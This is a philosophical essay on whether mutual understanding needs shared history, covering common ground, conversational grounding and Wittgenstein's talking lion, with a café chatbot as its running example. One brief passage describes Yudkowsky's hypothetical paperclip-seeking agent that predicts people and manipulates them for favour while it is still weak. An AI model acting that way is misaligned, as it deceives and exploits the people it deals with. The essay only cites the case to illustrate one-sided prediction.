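# Do agents need a shared history and a shared model of the world to understand each other?

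## What the claim says and how the argument for it runs

Philosophers, psychologists and neuroscientists have long asked what one mind needs to understand another. A common answer is that the two must be alike. On this view, people can tell what others mean, and roughly what they will do next, because they have similar bodies, brains and upbringings and live in overlapping cultures. Some who hold this view also conclude that people and AI systems cannot understand each other, however well the systems talk, because a machine has no ancestors or childhood.

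Suppose a woman sits down in a café and says "the usual, please" to whoever is getting the drinks. An old friend who has had breakfast with her every Saturday for ten years brings black tea with the milk on the side. A stranger from another country who has offered to go up to the counter may follow every word and still have no idea what to order. Now suppose the café takes orders through a chatbot that runs on a large language model (a neural network that has learned to predict text and then, usually, to act as an assistant). The chatbot can explain the phrase and can guess that she is more likely to want tea or coffee than soup, but, like the stranger, it lacks one fact, which is what she usually orders. The stranger may also need to hear about the custom, if people at home don't have a "usual". Either of them could find out what she wants by asking her.

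She would say "the usual" only to somebody she expected to know what it was. Vasil, Badcock and colleagues (2020) make the general point in *A World Unto Itself* that the more two people can take as shared, the less they have to say. One listener needs only the words "Santa Claus", while another needs to hear about the red suit and the presents. So the order goes smoothly when she correctly predicts what her friend knows and her friend correctly predicts what she wants.

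### The argument in four premises

The case against the chatbot, put as a chain, runs like this:

1. Mutual understanding requires mutual anticipation.
2. Anticipation requires shared structure, above all a common world-model.
3. Shared structure of the right kind comes only from shared history.
4. A system that people have built has no such history.

Therefore a built system cannot take part in mutual understanding.

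Mutual understanding means that two agents each grasp what the other means and why it acts, and that each can rely on the other to do the same. Anticipation means predicting what another agent will do or say well enough to act on the prediction. This is a modest standard, since the friend has to bring the right drink but doesn't have to predict the woman's next sentence. Shared structure is any similarity between two agents in body, concepts, biases or internal model, whatever produced it.

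The argument is valid in form. Understanding requires anticipation, anticipation requires shared structure, and shared structure requires shared history, so agents without a shared history cannot understand each other. But this follows only if each term keeps the same meaning throughout. The structure that anticipation requires must be the same structure that only shared history can supply, and that history must be the kind a machine lacks. Most of the argument's problems arise because "understanding", "history" and "requires" each have several meanings.

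### What "understanding" covers

A barista who speaks no English could learn that a certain string of sounds from this customer goes with black tea, and so predict her behaviour every time without interpreting her words. The stranger interprets her meaning correctly (she wants whatever she normally has) but still cannot predict which cup will please her. Two mourners at a graveside with no language in common may understand each other as subjects, as people with a point of view and a grief of their own, while interpreting hardly a word and predicting very little.

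Fuchs (2022), a psychiatrist and philosopher, discusses this last kind in *Understanding Sophia?*, where he describes it as understanding "not something, but someone". The paper is one of the fullest statements of the case against machines. In his example, a friend says "give me the hammer, please!" The hearer matches the word with what he already knows of hammers, grasps what the friend wants, and has the bodily know-how to pick the hammer up and pass it over. For Fuchs, the mark of understanding is the feeling of familiarity that comes with all this. Handing over the hammer is only a consequence, so a robot that passed the right hammer every time would still not have understood anyone. (The feeling cannot be enough on its own, since people often feel sure they have understood and then bring the wrong tool.) Fuchs also requires that the hearer take the speaker to be addressing him, and that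 the speaker be aware of the hearer as someone who can take it that way, so that each is a "you" for the other.

Prediction can also be one-sided. In *Sympathetic Minds*, a 2009 essay, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines an agent that wants only to have as many paperclips as possible and is not yet strong enough to get them without human help. It works out how people are likely to react and does whatever will win their favour, which may include smiling. To this agent, people are machines with buttons. Its predictions could be excellent, but nobody would call the relation mutual understanding.

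Prediction in both directions does not establish mutual understanding either. Poker players model each other intently but rely on nothing the other shows. Mutual prediction is therefore at most one condition of mutual understanding, and a person and a machine could meet it without meeting the others. Researchers who work with language models disagree about how much to aim for. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes that the system build a model of its user and help the user build an accurate model of the system. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) is more cautious, acknowledging that mutual knowledge and mutual belief may not make sense as a goal between people and language models.

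### Shared structure and shared history

A world-model is an agent's internal representation of how things are (the kettle is on, the milk is in the fridge) and how they change (kettles boil, milk left out goes sour). The agent predicts by applying what it knows about change to the present state, and it plans by predicting the results of several possible actions and comparing them to choose one. The model also covers other people, so the friend's includes the fact that the woman sleeps badly after coffee. *AI and World Models* (2026) accordingly places common ground, the information that speakers take for granted and believe the others take for granted too, inside each speaker's world-model, as a part that contains both physical facts and facts about what people think.

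Friston and Frith (2015) observe in *A Duet for one* that even perceiving a falling stone requires a model of how objects move under gravity. But nobody has to resemble a stone to predict it, so it is not obvious why two agents should need the same model to predict each other.

One reason is the complexity of the brain. Yudkowsky argues in *Sympathetic Minds* that a person could never work out a theory of another brain from scratch in a lifetime, so people use their own brain, the one comparable object they have, as a stand-in. He adds that this is how humans predict minds but "not the only possible way", since an artificial agent might model a person directly, as it would model anything else. Friston and Frith's reason is that two agents who model each other's models face an infinite regress, which similarity between them would stop.

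Even if agents must be alike to understand each other, it doesn't follow that they must share a past. Similar structure can arise from different origins, as when octopuses and vertebrates separately evolved camera-like eyes. Nor does a shared past guarantee likeness, since brothers who shared a bedroom for fifteen years can end up with opposite convictions. The word "only" therefore makes the third premise a strong claim, because it rules out every other route to likeness, including design, imitation and training on records that others left behind.

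The past in question may be of four kinds.

*Evolutionary history* is common descent. Yudkowsky's essay *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008) explains why it should make human minds alike. If a complex adaptation needs six genes working together, and each is independently present in a tenth of the population, the chance that one individual has all six is one in a million. The genes would then bring almost no advantage, so selection would not spread them. Complex machinery therefore has to evolve gene by gene, with each new gene spreading once those it depends on are nearly universal. By the time the machinery is elaborate, every member of the species has some version of it. Yudkowsky applies this to brains as well as wings. The calculation gives a good reason to expect likeness among people, but it has no bearing on whether something outside the species could come to be like them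 by another route.

*Developmental history* is how each agent grew up. Fuchs has both this and common descent in mind when he lists what human beings share by living: birth, growth, the need for air, food and warmth, waking and sleeping, and death. *Cultural history* covers the customs, stories and words that a group hands down, such as the story of Santa Claus. *Interactional history* is what two particular agents have done together, such as ten years of Saturday breakfasts. Vasil and colleagues treat human communication on much the same four scales. They propose that evolution has given human beings a standing expectation that others are "the same sort of creature" as themselves, and that people gather evidence for this by talking, over a conversation, a childhood or the life of a culture.

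The three listeners in the café differ on all this as follows.

| Kind of history shared with the woman | Old friend | Stranger from another country | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary | Yes | Yes | No |
| Developmental | Yes, much of it similar in detail | Yes, in outline | No infancy and no growth; training instead |
| Cultural | Yes | In part | Disputed: it never lived in the culture but learned from its texts |
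| Interactional | Ten years | None | None, unless it has served her before |

The stranger shares far more of the woman's past than the chatbot does, but that does not help him get the drink right. He lacks interactional history with her, which is the kind a machine can acquire most easily, by serving her for a few weeks and keeping the record. The premise that built systems have no shared history is most convincing when applied to evolution and childhood. Anyone using it against the chatbot has to show that understanding depends on those kinds of history.

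### Three senses of "necessary"

The claim that understanding requires a shared past can mean three things. In the constitutive sense, the shared past is part of what understanding is, just as being issued by the right bank is part of what makes a banknote genuine. A perfect copy from anywhere else is a forgery, even if shops accept it. In the causal sense, a shared past is needed to produce understanding but isn't part of it, as a tomato plant needs light to fruit although light is no part of a tomato. In the practical sense, a shared past is a great help, but people can come to understand each other without one.

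*Can social interaction constitute social cognition?* (De Jaegher, Di Paolo and Gallagher, 2010) draws a related distinction for live interaction between people. It asks whether interaction is only the context in which people understand each other, enables that understanding, or is part of it, and holds that interaction can sometimes do what psychologists had attributed to mechanisms inside the individual. Herschbach's *On the role of social interaction in social cognition* objects that the paper does not separate these roles clearly. Writing about shared history has the same problem, because writers often shift from one sense to another within a paragraph.

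The difference determines what evidence can show. Suppose the café has logged every order for ten years and installed its chatbot yesterday. This morning the woman says "the usual, please", and the chatbot has black tea sent over with the milk on the side. The chatbot has no past with her, so the causal claim that a listener needs one to get the order right is false. A defender might reply that history was still needed, because the log is a trace of dealings between the woman and the café. That is true, but it is a weaker claim, because it requires only that somebody had the history, not that the two parties now dealing with each other share it.

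The tea example does not count against the constitutive claim. Someone who thinks that understanding this woman consists partly in having lived alongside her will say that the chatbot got the drink right without understanding her, and that this would remain true however many drinks it got right. Fuchs holds this view about machines in general. He is willing to suppose that a future system could carry on any conversation and pass for human, but he denies that there would be mutual understanding even then. Because the constitutive claim does not predict that a machine will fail at any task, its defenders cannot cite a chatbot's mistakes as evidence for it. They have to argue instead that their definition captures what people value in being understood.

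The four premises form a chain, so the conclusion is only as strong as the weakest claim that one thing requires another. If shared history helps agents acquire shared structure but isn't required for it, it follows only that understanding will be harder for machines to reach than for people.

### Who finds which premise attractive

The link between understanding and anticipation appeals most to those who, like Friston and Frith, think of communication as each party predicting the other. Engineers who design teams of people and machines also value it. *A Multimodal Framework for Aligning Human Linguistic Descriptions with Visual Perceptual Data* (2026) lists mutual predictability as one of the things common ground gives a team.

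Friston and Frith's account also fits the premise that anticipation requires a common model, since it concerns agents that adopt the same generative model. In theories of the predictive brain, a generative model is a model of the world that produces expectations of incoming sensations. Their wider school is divided over the premise. *Active Inference and Cooperative Communication* uses the same framework to offer an "ecological" alternative to the view, held by Vasil and colleagues among others, that people communicate to align their mental states.

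Three largely unrelated groups support the historical premise. Evolutionary psychologists trace the similarity between humans to common descent. Philosophers who follow Wittgenstein tie the meaning of words to a form of life, the shared activities and reactions in which words are used. Defenders of teleosemantics hold that what a mental state means depends on what selection favoured it for doing, so a state with no such past would mean nothing. Yudkowsky agrees with the evolutionary psychologists about where human similarity comes from but rejects the idea that prediction in general requires similarity, so he accepts part of the argument but not its conclusion.

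Fuchs argues that a built system has no relevant history because designers install the states that govern a robot's behaviour, and whatever the robot learns afterwards does not rest on lived experience that it could consciously remember. His argument for the conclusion hardly relies on prediction, however. He argues that understanding someone requires sharing a form of life, which in turn requires having a living body. Proof that unlike agents can predict each other would therefore defeat the four-premise argument but not Fuchs's version of it.

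## What speakers must share in a conversation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) uses a pair of cases to distinguish common ground from information that people merely share. In the first, Betty emails Fred that she will be in town tomorrow, then sends the same message to Barney. Both men know she is coming, but neither knows that the other does. In the second, she sends one message to both of them, and Fred can ask Barney "so where shall we take her?" and expect an answer. The woman who orders "the usual" also relies on common ground, because her friend has to see that she is counting on being understood.

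### Two ways of defining common ground

The best-known definition takes the form of a list. A proposition p is common ground between two people when:

1. both believe p;
2. both believe that both believe p;
3. both believe that both believe that both believe p;

and so on without end. With "know" in place of "believe", the same list defines common knowledge, a notion that economists and computer scientists also use. Common knowledge is too strict for conversation, because nobody can know something false, and two people can perfectly well take it for granted that Napoleon was Greek.

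In *Assertion* (1978), the philosopher Robert Stalnaker described common ground as the set of possibilities that a conversation has left open. An assertion, once the hearer accepts it, removes the possibilities in which it is false, so "it will be warm enough to swim" rules out the cold afternoons. In *Common Ground* (2002), Stalnaker loosened the definition by basing it on acceptance, which means treating something as true for the purposes of the conversation. A proposition p is common ground if all the parties accept p, all believe that all accept it, all believe that all believe this, and so on. In one example, Alice remarks at a party that the man drinking a martini is a philosopher. Bob knows that the glass holds Perrier, but he also knows whom she means, so he can leave the mistake uncorrected. People who disagree about the facts can therefore still talk to each other if they can agree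 on what to treat as given.

The trouble with the list is that nobody could get through it. Each line stands for several propositions (I believe that you believe p, you believe that I believe it, and so on), and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science counts 30 of them in the first four lines for two people. For a guide with nine tourists the count is over 11,000. The psychologist Herbert Clark (1996), in *Using Language*, concludes that the list cannot describe what people have in their heads. He prefers a definition that goes back to the philosopher David Lewis's *Convention* (1969). On this definition p is common ground in a group if there is some basis b, such as an event or an agreement, that meets three conditions:

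1. everyone in the group has information that b holds;
2. b indicates to everyone that everyone has this information;
3. b indicates to everyone that p.

Stalnaker's example of a power cut shows how this avoids the infinite list. Two people are sitting in a room together one evening when the lights go out. Let b be the blackout and p the proposition that the clocks have stopped. Both people notice the blackout, which meets the first condition. Nobody could sit there without noticing it, so it gives each of them reason to think the other has noticed, which meets the second. Both know the clocks run on mains electricity, so it also gives each of them reason to think the clocks have stopped, which meets the third. These three conditions are enough. By applying the second and third repeatedly, anyone can work out that the first person has reason to think that the second has reason to think that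 the first has reason to think the clocks have stopped, but the two people don't have to. Lewis called the endless list "a chain of implications, not of steps in anyone's actual reasoning".

Clark adds that both people must have the same basis for the belief they share. Suppose he leaves his son a note saying he will be home at six, and so believes they both expect him then, but his son never reads it. The son believes the same thing because he left a note of his own, which Clark never got. Their beliefs match, but because each relies on a different note, neither is entitled to rely on the other.

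Lewis's derivation also needs assumptions beyond the three conditions. Each person has to assume that the other is rational, has the relevant background information and draws conclusions in much the same way. A visitor from a village where people wind every clock by hand would share with the Californian the knowledge that there had been a blackout, but not that the clocks had stopped, at least until somebody mentioned it. The shared-basis definition therefore requires some likeness between the parties, who must take the same event as a sign of the same thing and expect this of each other. That likeness can be as narrow as a belief about clocks, and it makes no difference whether the visitor got the belief by growing up with electric clocks or by reading the label on one.

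### Whether anyone ever has common knowledge

In *Meaning* (1972), the philosopher Stephen Schiffer defended the endless list by pointing out that most of what people know is implicit. An Oxford don knows that his maternal grandmother was not married to Mussolini, even if he has never thought about it. Schiffer suggested that people know most of the list in the same way. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues, the comparison fails because the don would agree about his grandmother as soon as anyone asked, but nobody would readily agree to the seventy-sixth line of the list.

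In *Uncommon Knowledge* (2018), Harvey Lederman argues that people never have common knowledge or common belief, or any approximation to them, because nearly everything they see or hear together might seem slightly different to each of them. His objection does not depend on how much a mind can hold. Suppose two people are looking at a mast that looks three metres tall to each of them, and each can see the other looking at it. The mast is plainly more than one metre tall. But for all the first person knows, it looks a centimetre shorter to the second. Someone to whom it looked 299 centimetres tall would have to allow that it might look 298 to the other, and someone to whom it looked 298 would have to allow 297. About two hundred such steps lead down to one metre, where an observer could no longer tell that the mast was taller than that. Each step adds another "knows that the other knows",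 so at some point the resulting statement is false, and the two people do not have common knowledge even that the mast is over a metre tall.

One reply is that conversation needs only the first few lines of the list. The philosophers Kent Bach and Robert Harnish stopped their definition of mutual belief at the third. The problem with the mast arises about two hundred lines down, and ordering in a café doesn't depend on anything that far down. Another reply draws on Lewis, who was describing reasons to believe rather than beliefs. People can have endlessly many reasons to believe things while forming actual beliefs only for the first few levels. This accounts for the limits of the mind, but it may not solve the problem with the mast, because the same steps apply to someone who has no reason to rule out a centimetre's difference.

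In Clark's account, people judge how good their evidence is that they share a piece of knowledge, and they do not need to be certain. When he and his son look at a conch shell together on a beach, they have excellent evidence that both know there is a shell between them, but poor evidence that both know it is six years old. People know they sometimes misjudge what they share, so they have ways of correcting mistakes. If humans never have more than this, lacking true common knowledge does not disqualify a machine from conversation.

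### Communities and acquaintances

Clark distinguishes *communal common ground*, which is based on belonging to the same community, from *personal common ground*, which is based on what particular people have experienced together.

He imagines meeting Ann, an eye doctor from New Zealand who loves classical music. Once she tells him where she is from, it is common ground that she knows what New Zealand's coins look like and who its prime minister is, though he does not. Their common ground grows much more when they find that they both love classical music. Each can then assume that the other knows how Mozart sounds and what a bassoon looks like, and can use the word "fermata" without explaining it.

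For Clark, a community is defined by expertise that its members expect of one another. Two eye doctors who trained on different continents and have never met can discuss a retina, because each has learned what eye doctors know and has grounds for thinking that the other has too. The cultural history this requires is quite loose, since the two must have learned the same things, but not necessarily together or from the same people.

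Strangers can quickly work out whether someone is a local. Ellen Isaacs and Clark (1987) had one person in each of 32 pairs, the director, tell the other how to arrange 16 postcards of New York landmarks. Both people were New Yorkers in some pairs, only one was in others, and neither was in the rest. Nobody knew beforehand whether their partner was a New Yorker. A director who said "Citicorp Center" showed that she was a local, and a partner who responded by asking about the angle of the photograph showed that he wasn't. After two postcards, people could tell New Yorkers from others 85 percent of the time, based on what their partners said rather than their accents. In another study that Clark describes, a student stopped people in Boston and asked the way to a department store. People gave him brief directions when he spoke in a local accent. They gave longer ones with more landmarks when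 he added that he was from out of town or put on a rural Missouri accent.

Some of this expertise comes from physical experience. Skiers take for granted the feel of hard snow under the skis and of cold hands warming up, and Clark thinks that people who have never had such experiences cannot understand them. He also treats humanity as the widest community. He assumes that any stranger, like him, has the same senses, notices sudden noises, and expects dropped things to fall. He may be wrong about a given person, but these assumptions let him start a conversation. The shared history behind them is evolutionary and developmental, since they depend on having a human body and having grown up among objects and other people.

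By definition, two people have personal common ground only if they have interacted. Friends have more of it than acquaintances, and couples often have a private vocabulary (Clark quotes a case in which "let's go for a bike ride" was an invitation to smoke marijuana). Clark also imagines a spy, Connie, who secretly learns as much about Ann as Ann's friend Ben knows. Connie still has no personal common ground with Ann, because Ann doesn't know that Connie knows these things.

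Like Connie, the café chatbot that has read ten years of orders has the facts without having been there. But if a sign on the counter tells customers that the chatbot can see their past orders, the woman has a reason to say "the usual" to it, and it has a reason to take her to mean the tea. The sign and the log together give them a shared basis, but only for that one piece of common ground.

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science takes a stricter view of chatbots. It says they can establish only limited personal common ground because they have no parents, home towns or hobbies, and that the only community they share with people is that of English speakers. It suggests that a nuclear physicist will wonder whether a chatbot can discuss leptons. She can find out by mentioning leptons, much as the people with the postcards did by mentioning a building. If expertise defines a community, a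 system that has learned physics from physicists' writings meets at least part of the requirement for membership. It lacks what Clark says only experience can give, and physicists may rely on that more than they realise.

### How speakers build it

Saying something does not by itself add it to common ground, because the listener may not have heard it or may have misunderstood it. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in communication*, argue that the parties must keep making sure they understand each other, a process known as conversational grounding. Clark and Krych (2004) break this process into levels, using the example of Alan asking Beth about some new signs. Alan first has to get Beth to attend to his voice, and if he fails she may say "pardon?" She then has to identify his words, understand what he means by them, and finally take up the question and answer it.

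*Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986) describes how two people settle what a phrase refers to. The speaker presents a phrase such as "the dog that just barked". The listener can accept it by saying "yes", nodding, or letting the conversation move on. A listener who missed a word can ask "the dog that just what?", one who thinks the description is wrong can object that the dog is a toy, and one who sees two dogs can ask which one the speaker means. The speaker then repairs or expands the phrase, and they repeat this until both accept it. Speakers also ask for help as they talk. In one example, a man said "that tree has, uh, uh" and his partner supplied "tentworms".

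People in a conversation aim to understand each other well enough for their current purpose. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science quotes an exchange in which Roger asked Nina whether she and her husband had a car. She wasn't sure she had heard him properly, so she repeated "have a car?" and answered "no" only after he said "yeah".

Speakers sometimes add to common ground by acting as if something already belonged to it. In Stalnaker's example, Alice tells Bob that she can't come to a meeting because she has to pick up her sister at the airport. Bob didn't know she had a sister, but he assumes that Alice knows whether she has one, and Alice can count on him to assume this. Her having a sister becomes common ground within seconds because they already shared the assumptions that people know their own families and that Alice was speaking honestly.

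Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs studied how people build common ground from very little, using tangrams, abstract figures made of simple geometrical shapes. Two students sat with an opaque screen between them, each with cards showing the same 12 figures. One student, the director, had the cards in a set order and had to get the other, the matcher, to rearrange a randomly ordered set to match. They could talk as much as they liked, and they did the task six times with the same figures. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) follow one pair's talk about a single figure. The director first said that it looked like someone trying to climb stairs, with one foot well above the other, and the pair needed 54 words and six turns to agree on the figure. Later they needed 11 words and two turns, and eventually only four words. Across all the pairs, directors used about 41 words per figure in the first round and about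 eight in the last.

In *Understanding by Addressees and Overhearers* (1989), Michael Schober and Clark tested whether people who only heard the descriptions would do as well as the matcher. These overhearers listened while a director and a matcher worked through the tangrams. They had the same figures and tried to arrange them from what they heard, but they could not speak. They got fewer figures right than the matchers did, even when they had listened from the beginning. They knew the language and had heard every word, but they couldn't ask which figure the director meant, and the director went on as soon as the matcher was satisfied.

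A system that reads a log of a conversation is in the overhearer's position, so a record may not fully replace shared history. But the overhearers still did far better than guessing, and a chatbot that has read the log can ask questions from then on.

The names that two people settle on in conversation are partly specific to that pair. In Susan Brennan and Clark's *Conceptual Pacts and Lexical Choice in Conversation* (1996), partners again matched cards, this time showing everyday objects. When the set contained several shoes, a director had to say something like "the loafer". When the set later contained only one shoe, "the shoe" would have been enough, but directors tended to keep using the established name with the same partner. With a new partner, they were more likely to go back to "the shoe". So a few minutes of shared history can change what people say, and they keep some track of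 whom they share it with.

### How much listeners rely on it from moment to moment

Two people can build common ground without using it to interpret every word. In *Taking Perspective in Conversation* (2000), Boaz Keysar and colleagues had a listener face a director across a grid of compartments. The listener could see into all of them, but panels hid the contents of some from the director. When the director asked for "the small candle", the listener could see three candles, but the director could not see the smallest, so the director had to mean the middle-sized one. Listeners often looked first at the hidden candle, and some reached for it. Keysar and colleagues concluded that listeners start from their own point of view and then use common ground to correct themselves.

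What people know themselves tends to influence their judgements of what others know. In a study by Susan Fussell and Robert Krauss that Clark reports, Columbia students looked at pictures of 15 public figures and rated how many of their fellow students could name each one. The ratings were very accurate, with a correlation of .95 with how many students actually could. But the students who could name General Alexander Haig, about half of them, thought he was much easier to identify than the other half did.

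Keysar's candle experiments left out the help that speakers normally give. Robert Hawkins and colleagues, in *The Division of Labor in Communication* (2021), found that directors who knew that some compartments were hidden from them gave fuller descriptions, enough to rule out things they couldn't see. The directors in the earlier experiments had been reading from a script. When a real partner gives these fuller descriptions, the listener has less reason to work out what the other can see. In *The Evolutionary Foundations of Common Ground* (2023), the philosopher Josh Armstrong concludes that people think about each other's beliefs when they expect trouble or run into it, and otherwise do without. A diner who points at a picture on the menu and says "I'll have this one" need not consider what the waiter believes. Keeping track of different partners doesn't always take such thought either.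 Armstrong cites work on memory suggesting that seeing a friend can simply bring back what the two of you have done and said together.

Both sides can be right. Listeners do use common ground, but often in a form that takes little effort, and they fall back on their own point of view when that is easier. This works well when the other person is similar to them. A speaker whose partner is different will guess wrong more often and have to ask more questions and clear up more misunderstandings. Similarity therefore saves effort, which gives some support to the second premise of the argument in its practical sense, but little to the stronger claim that different partners cannot understand each other at all.

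### Whether the capacity itself has a history

Two strangers who build common ground in an afternoon may be able to do so only because humans evolved the capacity for it. Armstrong argues that this capacity is old and that many social animals have it. Baboons grunt to show a particular member of the troop that they mean no harm. To work out whom a grunt is for, the others have to consider which way the caller is facing, rank and alliances, and who has just been fighting whom. The grunt then changes what they can expect of the caller. Baboons show no sign of having beliefs about beliefs, so if this is common ground, it cannot be defined as an endless list of beliefs about each other's beliefs. Children are further evidence against that definition, since they seem to need a good deal of conversation before they can think easily about what others believe.

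On Armstrong's own definition, p is common ground between two agents when each represents the other as a particular individual in the interaction, both accept p, and both would have accepted something else if the signs around them, or in their earlier dealings, had been different. He gives the example of two people in a coffee shop, one facing the window and the other with his back to it. A goat walks past. The first sees it directly, and the second sees it through his computer's camera, which the first knows nothing about. By Armstrong's definition, the goat is common ground. He accepts this because he thinks people can be ignorant of what is common ground between them. But the one facing the window will not ask "did you see its horns?", because she thinks he missed it. Mutual understanding, in which each can rely on the other, needs more than Armstrong's three conditions, even if it does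 not need the whole list.

He explains the capacity by the problems it solves. When animals deal with the same partners repeatedly, and each one's success depends on what the other chooses to do, those that remember their partners and form matching pictures of the situation will do better. In one species of seabird, pairs that had been together longer were better at taking turns feeding their young and raised more of them. Such pressures can act on birds as well as baboons. Humans then added to the capacity as they came to deal with more people, from further away, about things not in front of them.

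The human capacity for common ground certainly has an evolutionary history, but it does not follow that every agent with the capacity must have one. Armstrong's conditions concern what agents represent and remember and how they respond to each other, and he allows common ground "in principle, to any group of agents" with the right capacities for social representation and memory. His evolutionary account explains why animals have those capacities. Showing that only selection can supply them would take a further argument about what makes something a representation at all.

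Each particular conversation does seem to depend on a history of some kind. Clark observes that people build each new piece of common ground on an older one. Ann can tell him that she is from New Zealand only because they both speak English, are attending to each other and take her to be speaking seriously. If every piece needs an older one, the process needs a starting point, which Clark places in infancy. Small children treat much as common ground without a proper basis, apparently supposing that the people they talk to know everything. They raise their standards later, when the lower layers are already in place. These first assumptions do not have to be true, because people can correct wrong ones once they are talking.

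The students with the tangrams already had most of those layers when they sat down. One pair named the unnamed figure within a single session, but they did so by describing it in terms of stairs, feet and someone climbing. The matcher had to know what stairs were and how a body looks going up them, and had to be able to see a person in a few flat shapes.

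## Whether understanding a language requires a shared way of life

The students who saw someone climbing stairs in a tangram shared a language and the experience of climbing stairs. Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined a speaker who has the language but has lived a very different kind of life. "If a lion could talk, we wouldn't be able to understand it," he wrote in the late 1940s, in notes now known as *Philosophy of Psychology: A Fragment*. He gives no argument for this claim, and his readers disagree about what it means, though people often quote it as if it settled whether very different minds can understand each other.

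### Three readings of the talking lion

The lion in Wittgenstein's remark is imaginary and can talk, so observing real lions doesn't reveal what he meant. Many readers take the remark as a claim about species, that lions are too unlike people for either to understand the other. Sandis (2025), in *Understanding the Lion for Real*, quotes a critic who says that Wittgenstein should have got off his couch and watched some animals, because lions do communicate and people who study them can learn what they are communicating. The critic is right about real lions, and most people would understand a growl over a carcass.

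Wittgenstein's preceding remarks make another reading unlikely, that the lion's words would express a hidden experience too strange for people ever to grasp. He says that when he sees someone writhing in pain for an obvious reason, he does not think that the person's feelings are hidden from him. He then describes a traveller who has mastered the language of a country with entirely strange traditions but does not understand its people. He adds that this is not because the traveller doesn't know what they are saying to themselves: "We can't find our feet with them." Next he calls "I can't know what is going on in him" a picture, which expresses a conviction without giving reasons for it.

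Steven Burns, in *If a Lion Could Talk* (1994), starts from the traveller instead. To speak is to have mastered a practice in which other speakers respond to what you say and correct your mistakes, and the lion's practice belongs to a foreign way of life. Suppose the lion mentions that he has just taken over a pride and killed the cubs, as male lions often do. We understand every word, but we can't tell whether he is boasting, confessing or making small talk, or what he expects us to say. Knowing how it feels to be a lion might not help much, because we would need to know how lions make such remarks and how other lions take them.

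Burns says that the shared practices needed for normal understanding "would take years to build up". He compares the problem to more familiar ones, such as a husband's failure to understand what pregnancy is like for his wife. This reading fits the context best, but it softens Wittgenstein's remark that we couldn't understand the lion. If Burns is right, the remark supports the claim about shared history only in its practical sense.

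### One human form of life or many

Wittgenstein used the phrase "form of life" for the shared activities and reactions within which words have their use. Hacker (2015), in *Forms of Life*, points out that the phrase was already common in German and occurs only three times in the main text of the *Philosophical Investigations*. In one of these, Wittgenstein writes that people who share a language agree "not in opinions, but rather in form of life".

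Hacker explains this with rulers. Two people may agree that a certain stick is a metre long, but that agreement is useless unless they also lay the stick along a table and read off the length in the same way. They must usually get the same results, too. If no two people ever got the same answer, people would give up measuring, and "a metre long" would lose its use.

Some thoughts seem possible only within such practices. Wittgenstein says a dog can believe its master is at the door, but asks whether it can also believe he will come the day after tomorrow. It is hard to say what the dog could do to show this belief, since it has no calendar and no words for days. This somewhat supports the argument for shared history, because an agent that takes no part in a practice may be unable to mean certain things.

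How people come to agree is a separate matter. In a manuscript that Hacker cites, Wittgenstein answers that they do so through training, drill and the forms of their lives. Training takes time and usually other people, so the agreement normally has a history. But what Wittgenstein requires is that people now go on in the same way. A newcomer who measured as everyone else did and got the same results would meet the condition, whether he had learned from his mother or from a manual. (He would have to know how to follow a manual, which is a practice too.)

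Philosophers also disagree about how many forms of life human beings have. Newton Garver thought the whole species shares one, and that cattle and fish have others. Hacker thinks different cultures and periods have different ones, and that people today do not share one with the Elizabethans. Moyal-Sharrock (2016), in *Wittgenstein on Forms of Life, Patterns of Life and Ways of Living*, accepts part of each view by distinguishing, following Gertrude Conway, the one human form of life from the many forms of human life. All human beings eat, sleep, feel pain and live among others, but only some try to tell the future from a chicken's entrails. Stanley Cavell drew a similar distinction between a vertical sense of "form of life", which separates people from other animals, and a horizontal sense, which separates cultures.

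Garver's reading is the most useful to someone who wants to exclude lions and machines, since every human being would belong to the human form of life by birth. But according to Moyal-Sharrock, Garver makes the capacity for language the mark of that form of life, and a talking lion would have that capacity.

On Hacker's reading, different human groups have different forms of life. He thinks a little imagination can make other ways of thinking intelligible. For example, measuring with an elastic ruler sounds like nonsense until one remembers that people price goods in currencies whose exchange rates constantly change. Hacker therefore does not conclude that people can understand only their own form of life, which would mean that no historian could understand the Elizabethans.

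Moyal-Sharrock's reading gives the argument more support. She cites Wittgenstein's remark that "the common behaviour of mankind" is the system of reference people use to interpret an unknown language, and she thinks this behaviour is what lets any human being begin to understand another. A lion would lack much of it. But common behaviour, which some philosophers think a machine could share, is shared structure, a similarity between agents as they are now. Wittgenstein's remarks do not show that only a shared history could produce it.

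### Beliefs that seem to make no sense

In the 1960s, two philosophers disagreed about a case much like the traveller's. Alasdair MacIntyre discussed a report that an Aboriginal Australian people believed each person carried their soul in a piece of wood. Anyone who lost the wood anointed themselves as if for burial. MacIntyre knew what the words meant, but he thought the belief thoroughly incoherent and wrote that "we confront a blank wall here, so far as meaning is concerned".

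Peter Winch, in *Understanding a Primitive Society* (1964), replied that MacIntyre should look for something similar in his own life. People carry keepsakes of those they love, for example. Burns, a student of Winch's, gives the example of an engagement ring passed down through generations. A woman who loses it may feel deep remorse and beg forgiveness, but nobody supposes that she has a theory about what rings contain. Wittgenstein had recommended the same method, which he called finding and inventing "intermediate links".

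MacIntyre could answer that the comparison with the ring explains the anointing but not the belief, since the woman doesn't think her soul was in the ring. If we decide that the Aboriginal speaker means only that the wood was precious to him, we may have replaced his belief with one of ours. Winch's method can make a practice less baffling without showing that what people say about it is true or even consistent, and this may be enough to understand the people. The method does need some resemblance between the two lives, but MacIntyre had this with the Aboriginal people even though they shared no culture, because they all had things they would have hated to lose.

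### Translating from nothing

Winch and MacIntyre could start from a translation because somebody else had already learned the language. In *Word and Object* (1960), the philosopher W. V. O. Quine asked how anyone could produce the first translation. He imagined a translator trying to understand a speaker of a wholly unknown language without an interpreter or dictionary, and he called this task radical translation.

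The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes a translator who hears a speaker say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The translator would have said "Lo, a rabbit", so she writes that down as a guess. Once she thinks she has found the words for yes and no, she can point at other things and ask "gavagai?" If the speaker says yes to a rabbit of a different colour and no to an owl, her guess looks more likely to be right.

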